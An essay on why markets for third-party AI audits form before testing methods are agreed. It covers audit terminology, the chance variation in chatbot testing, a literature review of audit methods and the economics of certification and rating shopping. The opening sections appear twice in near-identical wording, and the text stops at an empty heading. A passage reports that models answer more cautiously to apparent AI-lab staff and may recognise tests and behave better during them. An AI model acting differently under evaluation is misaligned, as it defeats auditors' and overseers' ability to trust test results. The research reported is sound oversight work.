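# Why markets for third-party AI audits form before testing methods are agreed

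## Audits, evaluations and agreed tests

A third-party audit of an AI system is a systematic check by someone outside the company that builds or runs it. The auditor compares the system, or the company's practices, with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. Companies were buying these audits by 2020, when Pymetrics, which sells AI hiring tools, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to examine its algorithms. New York City and other jurisdictions have since made some audits compulsory, but the market has grown without an agreed way of doing them.

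When researchers and company founders launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in December 2023, the field had only a handful of reputable firms and no single agreed method for testing whether an AI system is dangerous, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). The association proposed to begin with the auditors themselves, through a code of conduct, training and eventually a certification programme. Two months later, Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* quoted Nicola Morini Bianzino, global chief technology officer of the accounting firm EY, on the business that the four largest accounting firms saw in auditing AI. He expected the work to resemble risk management at a bank, but said of an audit that would serve as a certifying mark, "honestly, I don't know technically how we would do that". KPMG's chief operating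 officer told Axios that her firm was already developing AI auditing services.

EY has experience auditing companies, but Bianzino lacked a test that would justify the mark. Explaining exactly what that means requires defining some terms.

### The parties and the words

Any check of this kind involves the company under examination (the auditee), the checker, and the people who rely on the result without seeing the evidence, such as a hospital choosing software, an insurer setting a premium, a regulator, or a job applicant. The process is formal because these people need to trust the result. A company that only wants to find its own faults can hire anyone it likes and keep the report private, but an insurer cannot redo the work and often cannot read the evidence, because much of it is confidential and takes an expert to interpret. The "third party" in "third-party audit" is the checker, who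 neither sells nor buys the system. The checker provides assurance, which is an outsider's statement, backed by evidence, that a claim is true or that a system meets a requirement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to distinguish the remaining terms. The paper was led from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), with co-authors at testing groups, universities and think tanks. To see how the terms differ, suppose a company releases a chatbot and states publicly that the chatbot cannot help an amateur break into a bank's network.

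An evaluation, in the everyday sense, measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, testers might set a chatbot a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Brundage and colleagues also apply the word to organisations, but the narrower sense is the one that matters for most arguments about auditing. The result is a score. Whether that score is good enough, and whether the company acted properly in light of it, are separate questions.

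Verification checks whether one specific claim is true. A checker might establish that a company's published score matches the one its engineers obtained, or that the version they tested is the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company's claim about how much computing power it used in training.

An audit is broader than an evaluation or a verification. In their definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. An auditor of our chatbot company might rerun the hacking tasks (evaluation), confirm the published figure (verification), interview staff and read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The auditor needs criteria to audit against, which may come from a law,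 industry practice or the company's own promises.

Certification is a third party's formal attestation that a product, process, system or person meets a requirement. It reduces the auditor's conclusion to a yes that a buyer can use without reading the report. Because the buyer doesn't see the report's caveats, certification relies more on the method than any other form of check does.

A standard is a published document, issued by a recognised body, that sets requirements or procedures. Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that an auditor is competent. Aerospace has both. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) note in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that outside auditors in aerospace must complete training in the industry's quality-management standard before they may conduct audits.

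People who work on AI use these words loosely, and the most common mistake is to call an evaluation an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how far a reader can trust an audit. They judged that auditing of the most advanced AI, in their full sense of the term, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Outside assessments varied in depth, and most were done by testers with no more access than an ordinary customer.

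### What makes a method agreed

An agreed method is a written test procedure that specifies what is tested, how it is measured and the pass mark. Different auditors apply it in the same way and reach the same verdict.

A pressure test of a steam boiler applies to one vessel, identified by its serial number, with a stated working pressure of, say, 100 pounds per square inch. The inspector fills the boiler with water, which barely compresses, so a weak vessel tends to split rather than explode as it would if full of steam. He raises the pressure to the level in the rule book, say one and a half times the working pressure, and holds it there for a stated time while he looks for leaks and bulges. If the boiler withstands 150 pounds per square inch without leaking or changing shape, it passes. A second inspector with an accurate gauge will almost always reach the same verdict. The test cannot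 show whether the stoker will let the water run low next winter or how much metal will be lost to rust in five years, but everyone who reads the certificate knows what was tested and how.

An auditor might test whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice by asking it which common painkiller is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin.

The first difficulty in an AI audit is defining what is being tested. A product's name covers an AI model, the hidden instructions that steer it and any filters around it, and the company can change any of these overnight. According to Brundage and colleagues, everyday obstacles to testing include providers switching to weaker or compressed versions without notice when their servers are busy, and updates during a test that invalidate earlier results.

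The test procedure also needs to settle whether the auditor writes like a pharmacist or a worried relative, because the choice matters a little. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported in August 2026. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the person appeared to work at an AI laboratory, the models answered more cautiously and their reasoning was longer and more critical. An auditor who sounds like an auditor may therefore see slightly different behavior from what a patient would see.

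Setting the pass mark is also hard. Someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as safe if it names the right drug but leaves out the dose, or if it is correct but contains so many warnings that nobody would act on it.

Even with all that settled, auditors can reach different verdicts by chance, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that it gives a dangerous answer at random once in fifty tries, and that the pass mark allows no dangerous answers. An auditor who asks once will pass it 98 times in 100, and one who asks twenty times will pass it about 67 times in 100 (0.98 to the power of 20). Two auditors who each ask twenty times will therefore disagree in about 44 cases out of 100 (2 × 0.67 × 0.33), though neither has made a mistake. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, an auditor must ask 149 times, and that covers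 only one question about one pair of drugs. The written procedure should therefore set the number of repetitions, and the pass mark should set the number of dangerous answers allowed, before testing starts.

Even when two auditors agree on their findings, an employer may also still not know how well the software it is paying for works. The Northeastern team found that Pymetrics' software selected roughly equal proportions of men and women, and of people from different racial groups, but did not show that it picked the best candidates for any job.

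### What AI auditing has and lacks in 2026

AI auditors come closest to having a defined object to audit, mainly when that object is a model on its own. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57 per cent of the measures proposed for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent the full system. Yet a good deal of harm arises from what surrounds the model, such as how staff are told to use it. The American insurer UnitedHealthcare allegedly pressed its staff to follow an algorithm strictly in decisions to cut off care for critically ill patients, though the algorithm was only supposed to guide them. A test of the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed this pressure. Davis and colleagues also found audits that claim to cover a whole system but report only model-level figures, including one of software for diagnosing skin cancer.

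Many audit procedures exist, but few people use the same ones. The best count comes from the same review by Davis and colleagues, published in August 2026, which covers only audits of system integration. These audits examine how the parts of an AI system fit together, or how the system fits its users, its surroundings or other AI systems. Davis and colleagues excluded audits of a model alone. In November 2024 they searched six academic databases and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259 records, including 1,443 duplicates. After screening they kept 58, all in English, about four fifths of them journal articles or conference papers. They left out standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the engineers' body IEEE because these were inaccessible or underdeveloped.

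The 58 documents described more than 28 distinct approaches, from frameworks and scorecards to simulations and plug-ins, for auditing 33 different qualities. Technical performance was the most common quality, covered in 69 per cent of the documents, followed by transparency, accountability and robustness. The average document covered seven qualities, and one covered 18. In total, 65.5 per cent of the documents (the discussion says "over 66%") proposed an audit rather than applying an existing method. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification, and over half did not make clear who the auditor was.

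Davis and colleagues' search covered scholarship up to late 2024, so their findings are of little use for judging what commercial auditors do for paying clients, and they don't cover the standards the team set aside or anything published since. A young research field also tends to produce proposals faster than trials. Still, scholars studying the same kind of audit had not converged on a way to do it, and other evidence points the same way. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), relying on work from 2023, reports that the few existing frameworks for AI auditing differ in scope, metrics and methodology. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators of the most advanced models use such divergent threat models and scoring rubrics that comparing one assessment with another is difficult or meaningless.

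The most obvious gap is the lack of an agreed pass mark. Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria by which a model passes or fails are often implicit, and that organisations differ on what makes a capability dangerous. Only about a third of the documents in the integration review led to a pass, a fail or some other categorical decision. Fairness testing has the same problem, although its measures are better developed than those in most of the field. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, had to choose its own tolerance, 0.05, which it calls "a diagnostic criterion, not a fairness standard".

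Two auditors can correctly report very different results for the same software if they use different measures. Two quantities in that study are the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates among groups, and the ratio of the lowest to the highest. If software selects 10 per cent of one group of applicants and 6 per cent of another, the gap is 0.04, which is inside the tolerance, but the ratio is 0.6, which means that applicants in the second group are selected only three fifths as often.

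Researchers use inter-rater reliability to measure how far different auditors reach the same verdict. When Davis and colleagues measured it for their own sorting of documents, the reviewers agreed on 82 per cent of the first 50. For AI audits the signs are discouraging. Semafor reported that in late 2023 researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a state-backed think tank wrote that China's many testing standards often yield different results. Brundage and colleagues add that many evaluations depend on private prompts or particular human experts, and that even with a published method, small differences in set-up can change the result substantially.

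Evaluators also acknowledge limits that a shared procedure would not remove. Alex Mallen, of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to ensure that results "actually tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, expects accuracy to fall as testers move from single models to systems and then to groups of interacting AI agents, since each step adds sources of variation. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person they were talking to, and that this is no longer visible in newer models. Mallen still sees some value in evaluations, and thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems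 are not gaming their tasks to serve some long-term goal.

There are reasons not to rush to standardize testing methods. Brundage and colleagues want standard criteria and a standard process, but they also want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and to widen an inquiry when something turns up. They argue that early rules could lock in immature practice, and that loosely structured attempts to break a system find faults that no checklist anticipates. Several founders of the auditors' association similarly argued in 2023 that nobody can audit an algorithm that approves healthcare claims in the same way as one that sets car insurance premiums. I find this a persuasive argument for agreeing on many methods, each for a narrow type of system, but a weaker argument for having none.

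## Audits, evaluations and agreed tests

A third-party audit of an AI system is a systematic check by someone outside the company that builds or runs it. The auditor compares the system, or the company's practices, with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Companies were buying audits by 2020, when Pymetrics, a firm that sells AI hiring tools, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to examine its algorithms. New York City and other jurisdictions have since made some audits compulsory, but the market has developed without an agreed way to conduct them.

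When researchers and company founders launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors in December 2023, the field had only a handful of reputable firms and no single agreed method for testing whether an AI system is dangerous, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). The association proposed to start with the auditors, through a code of conduct, training and eventually a certification programme. Two months later, in Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*, Nicola Morini Bianzino, global chief technology officer of the accounting firm EY, described auditing AI as a business opportunity for the four largest accounting firms and said the work might resemble risk management at a bank. But when discussing an audit that would serve as a certifying mark, he said, "honestly, I don't know technically how we would do that". KPMG's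 chief operating officer said her firm was already developing AI auditing services.

Bianzino lacked a test that would justify the mark, though he was hardly ignorant of auditing, since EY audits companies. Explaining exactly what such a test would have to do requires some terms.

### The parties and the words

Any check of this kind involves the company being examined (the auditee), the checker, and the people who rely on the result without seeing the evidence, such as a hospital choosing software, an insurer setting a premium, a regulator, or a job applicant. The process is formal because these people rely on it. A company that only wants to find its own faults can hire anyone it likes and keep the report private. An insurer cannot redo the work, and often cannot read the evidence, because much of it is confidential and takes an expert to interpret. The "third party" in "third-party audit"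 is the checker, who neither sells nor buys the system. The checker provides assurance, which is an outsider's statement, backed by evidence, that a claim is true or that a system meets a requirement.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) carefully try to distinguish the remaining terms in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) with co-authors at testing groups, universities and think tanks. To illustrate their distinctions, suppose a company releases a chatbot and states publicly that it cannot help an amateur break into a bank's network.

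In everyday use, an evaluation measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give a chatbot a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Brundage and colleagues also apply the word to organisations. An evaluation of an AI system produces a score, but judging whether that score is good enough, or whether the company acted properly in light of it, is a separate task.

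Verification checks whether one specific claim is true. A checker might establish that the company published the score its engineers obtained, or that the version they tested is the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues give the example of checking a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

An audit is broader than an evaluation or a verification. In their definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. An auditor of the chatbot company might rerun the hacking tasks (evaluation), confirm the published figure (verification), interview staff and read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The auditor needs criteria to audit against, which may come from a law, industry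 practice or the company's own promises.

Certification is a third party's formal attestation that a product, process, system or person meets a requirement. A buyer can use a certificate without reading the auditor's report, but the certificate leaves out the report's caveats, so certification depends heavily on a sound audit method.

A standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets requirements or procedures. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that an auditor is competent. Aerospace has long had both published standards and formal requirements for auditors. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) note in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that outside auditors in aerospace must complete training in the industry's quality-management standard.

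People who work on AI use the words "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. Davis and colleagues concluded that the AI audits they reviewed were closer to evaluations than to formal audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to mark how far a reader can trust an audit. They judged that, at the end of 2025, full auditing of the most advanced AI, as they define it, did not yet exist. Outside assessments did exist, but they varied in depth, and testers with no more access than an ordinary customer did most of them.

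### What makes a method agreed

An agreed method is a written procedure that specifies what is tested, how to measure it and what mark it must reach to pass. Different auditors apply it in the same way and reach the same verdict.

The pressure test for a steam boiler is an example of an agreed test. The inspector tests a particular boiler, identified by its serial number, with a stated working pressure of, say, 100 pounds per square inch. He fills it with water, which barely compresses, so a weak boiler tends to split rather than explode as it would if full of steam. He then raises the pressure to the level in the rule book, say one and a half times the working pressure, and holds it there for a stated time while he looks for leaks and bulges. If the boiler withstands 150 pounds per square inch without leaking or changing shape, it passes. A second inspector with an accurate gauge would almost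 always reach the same verdict the next day. The test can't show whether the operator will let the water run low next winter or how much the metal will rust in five years, but everyone who reads the certificate knows which boiler was tested and how.

To learn whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice, an auditor might ask it which common painkiller is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin.

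It is hard to pin down what an AI audit should test. A product's name covers an AI model, the hidden instructions that steer it and any filters around it, and the company can change any of these overnight. Brundage and colleagues note, among other practical obstacles to testing, that providers swap in weaker or compressed versions without notice when their servers are busy, and that updates during a test invalidate the earlier results.

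The test procedure also has to specify whether the auditor types like a pharmacist or like a worried relative, because the choice can slightly affect the results. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, describes an experiment that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported in August 2026. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the apparent identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI laboratories, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. An auditor who sounds like an auditor may therefore see slightly different behaviour from what a patient would see.

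Setting the pass mark is no easier, because someone has to decide which answers count as safe. The chatbot may name the right drug but leave out the dose, or give a correct answer with so many warnings that nobody would act on it.

Even with all that settled, auditors can reach different verdicts by chance, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer at random once in fifty tries, and the pass mark allows no dangerous answers. An auditor who asks once will pass it 98 times in 100. An auditor who asks twenty times will pass it with probability 0.98 to the power of 20, about 0.67. Two auditors who each ask twenty times will therefore reach opposite verdicts in about 44 cases out of 100 (2 × 0.67 × 0.33), though neither has made a mistake. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, an auditor must ask 149 times,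 and that is for a single question about one pair of drugs. The written procedure should therefore set the number of repetitions, and the pass mark should set the number of tolerable bad answers, before anyone starts.

Agreement among auditors also does not show that a product works well. The Northeastern team found that Pymetrics' software selected roughly equal proportions of men and women, and of people from different racial groups, but did not show that it picked the best candidates for any job. Two auditors could agree on those proportions, and an employer would still not know how well the software chose candidates.

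### What AI auditing has and lacks in 2026

AI auditors come closest to having a clearly defined thing to audit when they examine a model on its own. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57 per cent of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent the full system. Yet much harm arises outside the model itself. The American insurer United Healthcare allegedly pressed its staff to follow an algorithm strictly in deciding when to cut off care for critically ill patients, though the algorithm was only a guideline. Testing the algorithm's accuracy would not have detected this pressure. Davis and colleagues also found audits that claim to cover a whole system but report only model-level figures, including one of software for classifying skin cancer.

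Many audit procedures exist, but few are widely shared. The most detailed count comes from the same review by Davis and colleagues, published in August 2026, but it covers only audits of system integration, which examine how the parts of an AI system fit together, or how the system fits its users, its surroundings or other AI systems. It excluded audits of a model alone. In November 2024 they searched six databases and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259 records, including 1,443 duplicates. After screening they kept 58, all in English, about four fifths of them journal articles or conference papers. They left out standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the engineers' body IEEE because these were inaccessible or underdeveloped.

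Those 58 documents described more than 28 distinct approaches, from frameworks and scorecards to simulations and plug-ins, for assessing 33 qualities. Technical performance was the most common quality, appearing in 69 per cent of the documents, followed by transparency, accountability and robustness. The average document covered seven qualities, and one covered 18. Of the documents, 65.5 per cent (the discussion section gives "over 66%") proposed an audit instead of applying an existing method. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification, and over half did not specify an auditor role.

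Davis and colleagues searched only scholarship up to late 2024, so their findings are a poor guide to what commercial auditors do for clients, and they don't cover the standards the review excluded or anything published since. A young research field also tends to produce proposals faster than trials. Still, scholars studying the same kind of audit had not converged on a method. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), drawing on work from 2023, likewise reports that the few existing frameworks for AI auditing differ in scope, metrics and methodology. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors of the most advanced models use such different threat models and scoring rubrics that comparing their assessments is difficult or meaningless.

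Audits most plainly lack an agreed pass mark. Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria for passing or failing a model are often implicit, and that organisations differ on what makes a capability dangerous. Only about a third of the documents in the integration review led to a pass, a fail or some other categorical decision. Fairness testing has the same problem, even though its measures have precise formulas. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits reproduce, needed a threshold and uses a tolerance of 0.05, which it describes as "a diagnostic criterion, not a fairness standard".

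The choice of measure can matter as much as the number. The measures in that study include the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates among groups, and the ratio of the lowest to the highest. If software selects 10 per cent of one group of applicants and 6 per cent of another, the gap is 0.04, inside the tolerance. But the ratio is 0.6, so applicants in the second group succeed only three fifths as often. One auditor could report the gap and another the ratio, and both would be right, but they would give their clients very different impressions of the software.

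Researchers can measure how consistently different auditors reach the same verdict, which they call inter-rater reliability. Davis and colleagues measured it for their own sorting of documents, and their reviewers agreed on 82 per cent of the first 50. For AI audits the signs are discouraging. In late 2023 researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a state-backed think tank wrote that China's many testing standards often yield different results, according to Semafor. Brundage and colleagues add that many evaluations depend on private prompts or specialised human expertise, and that small differences in set-up can change the result substantially even when the method is published.

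Evaluators acknowledge that test results may not show how a model behaves elsewhere, a limit that a shared procedure would not remove. Alex Mallen, of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to ensure that results "actually tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says that each step from a single model to a system, and then to a group of interacting AI agents, adds sources of variation to the result. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person they were talking to, and that this is no longer visible in newer models. Mallen nevertheless thinks there is now fairly strong evidence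 that current systems are not gaming their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal.

There are reasons not to settle on a testing method too quickly. Brundage and colleagues want standard criteria and a standard process, but they also want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and to widen an inquiry when they find a problem. They argue that early rules could lock in immature practice, and that loosely structured attempts to break a system find faults that no checklist anticipates. Several founders of the auditors' association argued in 2023 that nobody can audit an algorithm that approves healthcare claims in the same way as one that sets car insurance premiums. That is a better argument for agreeing on many methods, each for a narrow type of system, than for having no agreed methods.

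Conventional information security audits, which AI companies need like any other company, are mature and have established criteria. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has issued a voluntary standard, AEF-1, on the conditions under which evaluators work and the conflicts of interest they should disclose. It leaves the choice of test to the evaluators. In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In November, a group of experts assembled by California's governor is due to recommend whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit.

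## Why checks are sold before the tests are agreed

A company may have good reason to pay for an audit even if no test has been agreed. Some clients want to know whether their system works, but others want a document that helps them win a contract, and the document's value depends on what buyers believe about it. Economists have studied this kind of trade since 1970, mostly using the examples of used cars, bonds and company accounts. Their models help explain why auditors find customers before they settle on a method, and how the lack of a method then affects the market.

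### What the buyer cannot see

Suppose several companies sell software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A licence for the worst product is worth nothing to a hospital, a licence for the best is worth $100 a day, and the rest are spread evenly in between. The makers know roughly how good their products are but the hospital does not, so it offers every maker the average value, $50 a day. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on second-hand cars described how owners of good cars may refuse to sell at an average price, which lowers the average value of the cars still for sale and leads buyers to offer less. Similarly, if the makers of all products worth more than $60 a day withdraw, the remaining products are worth $30 on average, and the hospital will now offer only $30.

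Akerlof's car buyers eventually find out what they have bought. Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in 1973 that buyers of some goods and services, which economists now call credence goods, never do. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the research, Dranove and Jin (2010) give the example of a driver whose brakes wear out early and who can't tell whether they were defective. Hospitals that buy software for sorting patients have the same problem. A patient who waited too long might have got worse anyway, and the hospital can't tell what better software would have done.

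Sellers can also reassure buyers with brands and warranties, but both work poorly here. Brands depend largely on customers' experience, and customers learn little from experience if they cannot judge the result. Dranove and Jin note that warranties are uncommon for professional services because buyers have trouble judging quality even afterwards, and that hospitals almost never offer them.

An outside check could separate good software from bad, and the makers of good software would pay for it. But the hospital cannot judge the check either. If the certificate it sees is wrong, it may never find out, for the same reason it never finds out whether the software is good. An audit of a credence good is therefore also a credence good. Two auditors may issue certificates that look alike even if one spent three months on the job and the other three days.

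### What a certificate is worth

Suppose a company is bidding for a contract that would earn it $1 million after the cost of the work. A $50,000 certificate would raise its chance of winning from 30 to 40 per cent, so the certificate is worth $100,000 to the company (0.10 × $1 million). Any rise of more than five percentage points would justify the fee. The accuracy of the audit does not enter this calculation, whatever the figures, so a company with dangerous software can make the same calculation as one with excellent software.

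A strict audit may be worth less to the client than a lenient one if the hospital cannot tell them apart. If a strict auditor would pass the product only six times in ten, the company can expect $60,000 of benefit for its $50,000 fee. A lenient auditor who passes every product offers the full $100,000 for the same fee.

The ten points are the weakest part of the sum. If hospitals noticed that certified products did no better than others, they would stop giving certificates any weight, and companies would stop paying for them. But hospitals learn this slowly with a credence good, and some buyers have little reason to learn it at all. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), a model of the agencies that grade bonds, includes similar buyers, investors who take ratings at face value. These might be pension fund managers whose pay depends only slightly on how their investments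 perform, or managers whose rules let them buy only well-rated bonds. A purchasing officer whose form has a box for "independent audit" is in a similar position.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits also provide comfort and a way to share blame. A manager whose certified software fails can say that an independent expert approved it, while one who bought uncertified software has to defend the decision alone. For this purpose, the audit has to look respectable but doesn't have to be accurate. Power also observed that when an audit fails, people tend to ask for more auditing. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) quotes his definition of an audit, which does not require auditors to share a test.

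Faveri and Auld also describe a case in which a narrow audit may have protected the auditor more than the people affected. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. TÜV India had audited the facility against a supplier code of conduct. They write that the auditor avoided questions of legal liability because the code did not cover the building's structural soundness.

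Once some companies have certificates, the others come under pressure to get them. Economists call the extreme version "unraveling". The best seller discloses its quality, the second best follows so that buyers won't group it with the rest, and so on until only the worst stays silent. For this to happen, buyers must assume the worst about a silent seller and understand what the certificate measures. Dranove and Jin list an unclear certification standard among the reasons unraveling can fail. AI auditing has this problem, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of a bad product. A hospital group that requires bidders to have a certificate creates the same pressure, even if it infers nothing about quality from a missing one. This pressure can hurt sellers who have done nothing wrong. In the model of Creane, Jeitschko and Sim, certification can cause the market for uncertified goods to collapse,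 which may leave society considerably worse off.

Hospitals could hire the auditors themselves, and they would have more reason than the maker to want strict ones. But a hundred hospitals would each pay for the same examination, while the maker pays once and shows the certificate to all of them. An auditor could also try to sell its findings to buyers. According to work by Durbin that Dranove and Jin cite, however, buyers who haven't paid can often guess the verdict from prices or from what other people buy, as a passer-by can guess from a long queue that a restaurant has good reviews. For these reasons the auditee usually pays, and researchers have measured the effects of that arrangement on pollution audits.

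### Who would write the method

Developing an agreed method costs money, and most of the benefit goes to firms that did not pay for it. Suppose a careful method for testing patient-sorting software would cost $2 million to develop, and each of ten auditing firms would gain $500,000 from it because hospitals would trust their certificates more. The firms would gain $5 million in total, but a firm that developed the method alone would lose $1.5 million while its nine rivals each gained $500,000. These figures are invented, but a new field with many small firms is likely to have this problem.

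An auditor may also prefer to keep its method private. When every firm applies the same test, clients have fewer reasons besides price to choose one over another. A private method gives the firm a selling point, and outsiders can't easily compare the firm's results with a rival's.

Even an auditor willing to pay for a good method would have trouble writing one at the start, because it would not yet know what usually goes wrong. The first auditors of the hospital's software might learn that it underrates patients who describe severe pain calmly, or that nurses stop reading its warnings after a few weeks. Somebody has to find these faults before anyone can write a procedure that tests for them. Faveri and Auld, summing up a workshop on AI regulation, suggest that early audits may matter as much for making the industry's practices visible as for enforcing rules. This is a reasonable defence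 of selling audits before the method exists, since some early audits are in effect research. The defence is weaker if the reports stay confidential, because what an auditor learns then helps only itself and its client.

Beneficiaries can overcome the cost problem if they already have an organisation that can act for all of them. The Chicago Board of Trade, a grain exchange, set up a system for grading wheat in 1848. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, which represented American fire insurers, founded a bureau in 1894 to test electrical devices for a fee. AI auditing has trade bodies too, but so far they have concentrated on auditors' conduct.

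Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, found that companies and nonprofits were selling, or preparing to sell, ethics audits, data audits and training for auditors before a method was agreed. Faveri and colleagues expected audits to become slower and more expensive because qualified people were scarce. The shortage may delay clients, but it may also attract new firms because the available auditors can charge more.

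### Trying several auditors

When auditors use different methods, a client can approach several and keep the verdict it likes. Suppose each of five auditors uses its own method and has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system. A client who tries all five has about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one pass. If all five use one shared method that gives the same verdict whoever uses it, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

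Buyers of certified software face more risk when developers can try several auditors. Suppose that half of all systems are dangerous, that safe ones always pass, and that each of five auditors independently passes one dangerous system in five. If every developer visits one auditor, about one certified system in six is dangerous. If the developers of dangerous systems try all five, the share rises to about two in five, even though each auditor is as accurate as before.

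This illustration treats the auditors' mistakes as independent. Real auditors learn from one another and often use the same public tests, so their mistakes overlap and the true figure would lie between 20 and 67 per cent. A shared method also has to give consistent results when repeated. If it allows an auditor to question a chatbot only a few times, the client can rerun the test and may get a better result by chance.

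Shopping for a certificate also has to be cheap to be worthwhile. At $50,000 for every attempt, the company in the earlier example would not shop with a dangerous system, because a one-in-five chance of a certificate worth $100,000 is worth only $20,000. It would shop if auditors gave a free preliminary opinion, or charged only for reports that the client chose to use. Credit rating agencies worked roughly that way before the financial crisis of 2008. The American securities regulator found that an agency typically received its fee only if it issued the rating. Bolton and colleagues quote a president of Moody's acknowledging that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

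Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed that shopping can bias published ratings even if every agency is honest. In their model, each agency reports an unbiased estimate, but bond issuers choose which estimates to publish and leave out the low ones, so published ratings are too high on average. The less precise the estimates, the more they differ and the more an issuer gains by choosing. The result depends on investors not adjusting for this selection. This is the published model closest to the five-auditor calculation, and it suggests that shopping will do the most damage where systems are hardest to assess.

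Bolton and colleagues drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. The agency sees an imperfect signal of its quality and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. An agency that rates a bad investment highly loses reputation if the investment defaults. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance of a good rating. Over a broad range of conditions, one agency is more efficient than two. When they extended the model to two periods, so that the model itself determined the reputation loss, one agency was more efficient in every case.

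Bolton and colleagues also found that agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and the risk of exposure is lower. Some evidence fits the theory. Becker and Milbourn (2009) found that corporate bond ratings got worse as competition from a third agency, Fitch, increased. Another study found that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. These are correlations in a single industry, and other things were changing at the same time, but sellers in that industry choose and pay the agencies that rate their complicated products.

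Competition can also reward leniency openly. Dranove and Jin cite Hubbard's (1998) study of US garages that test car exhaust, where a reputation for easy passes can bring an inspector more business. Many local motor vehicle departments respond by testing inspectors anonymously. Faveri and colleagues expect something similar among the bodies that train and certify AI auditors, two of which were already running programmes in 2024. If more bodies compete on price and speed, the quality of training may fall, so Faveri and colleagues recommend a legal minimum for training and credentials.

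Bolton and colleagues considered a plan under which issuers would pay for a rating before seeing it. In their model, this removes an agency's reason to inflate ratings, because the agency gets its fee whatever it reports. An issuer could still buy several ratings and hide the bad ones, so Bolton and colleagues would also require every requested rating to be published. They acknowledge that an agency paid in advance may do less work, so someone may need to supervise its methods.

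*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, by Sangiorgi and Spatt, explains that an issuer can safely hide a bad rating when investors don't know which ratings it has bought, because they can't tell whether a missing rating ever existed. If investors do know, they assume that any missing rating is bad, so the issuer might as well publish everything. For AI, a public register of which auditors a company had hired might therefore achieve much of what a rule forcing it to publish their reports would.

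Such a register would also change the argument for a shared method. A hospital that saw all the results and required a pass from five independent audits would accept only about one in 3,000 dangerous systems (0.2 to the power of 5). If the auditors shared one method, the hospital would still accept one in five, because all five would make the same mistake. Different methods therefore protect buyers who see every result, but put them at risk when the client chooses which results to show.

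### Why auditing concentrates

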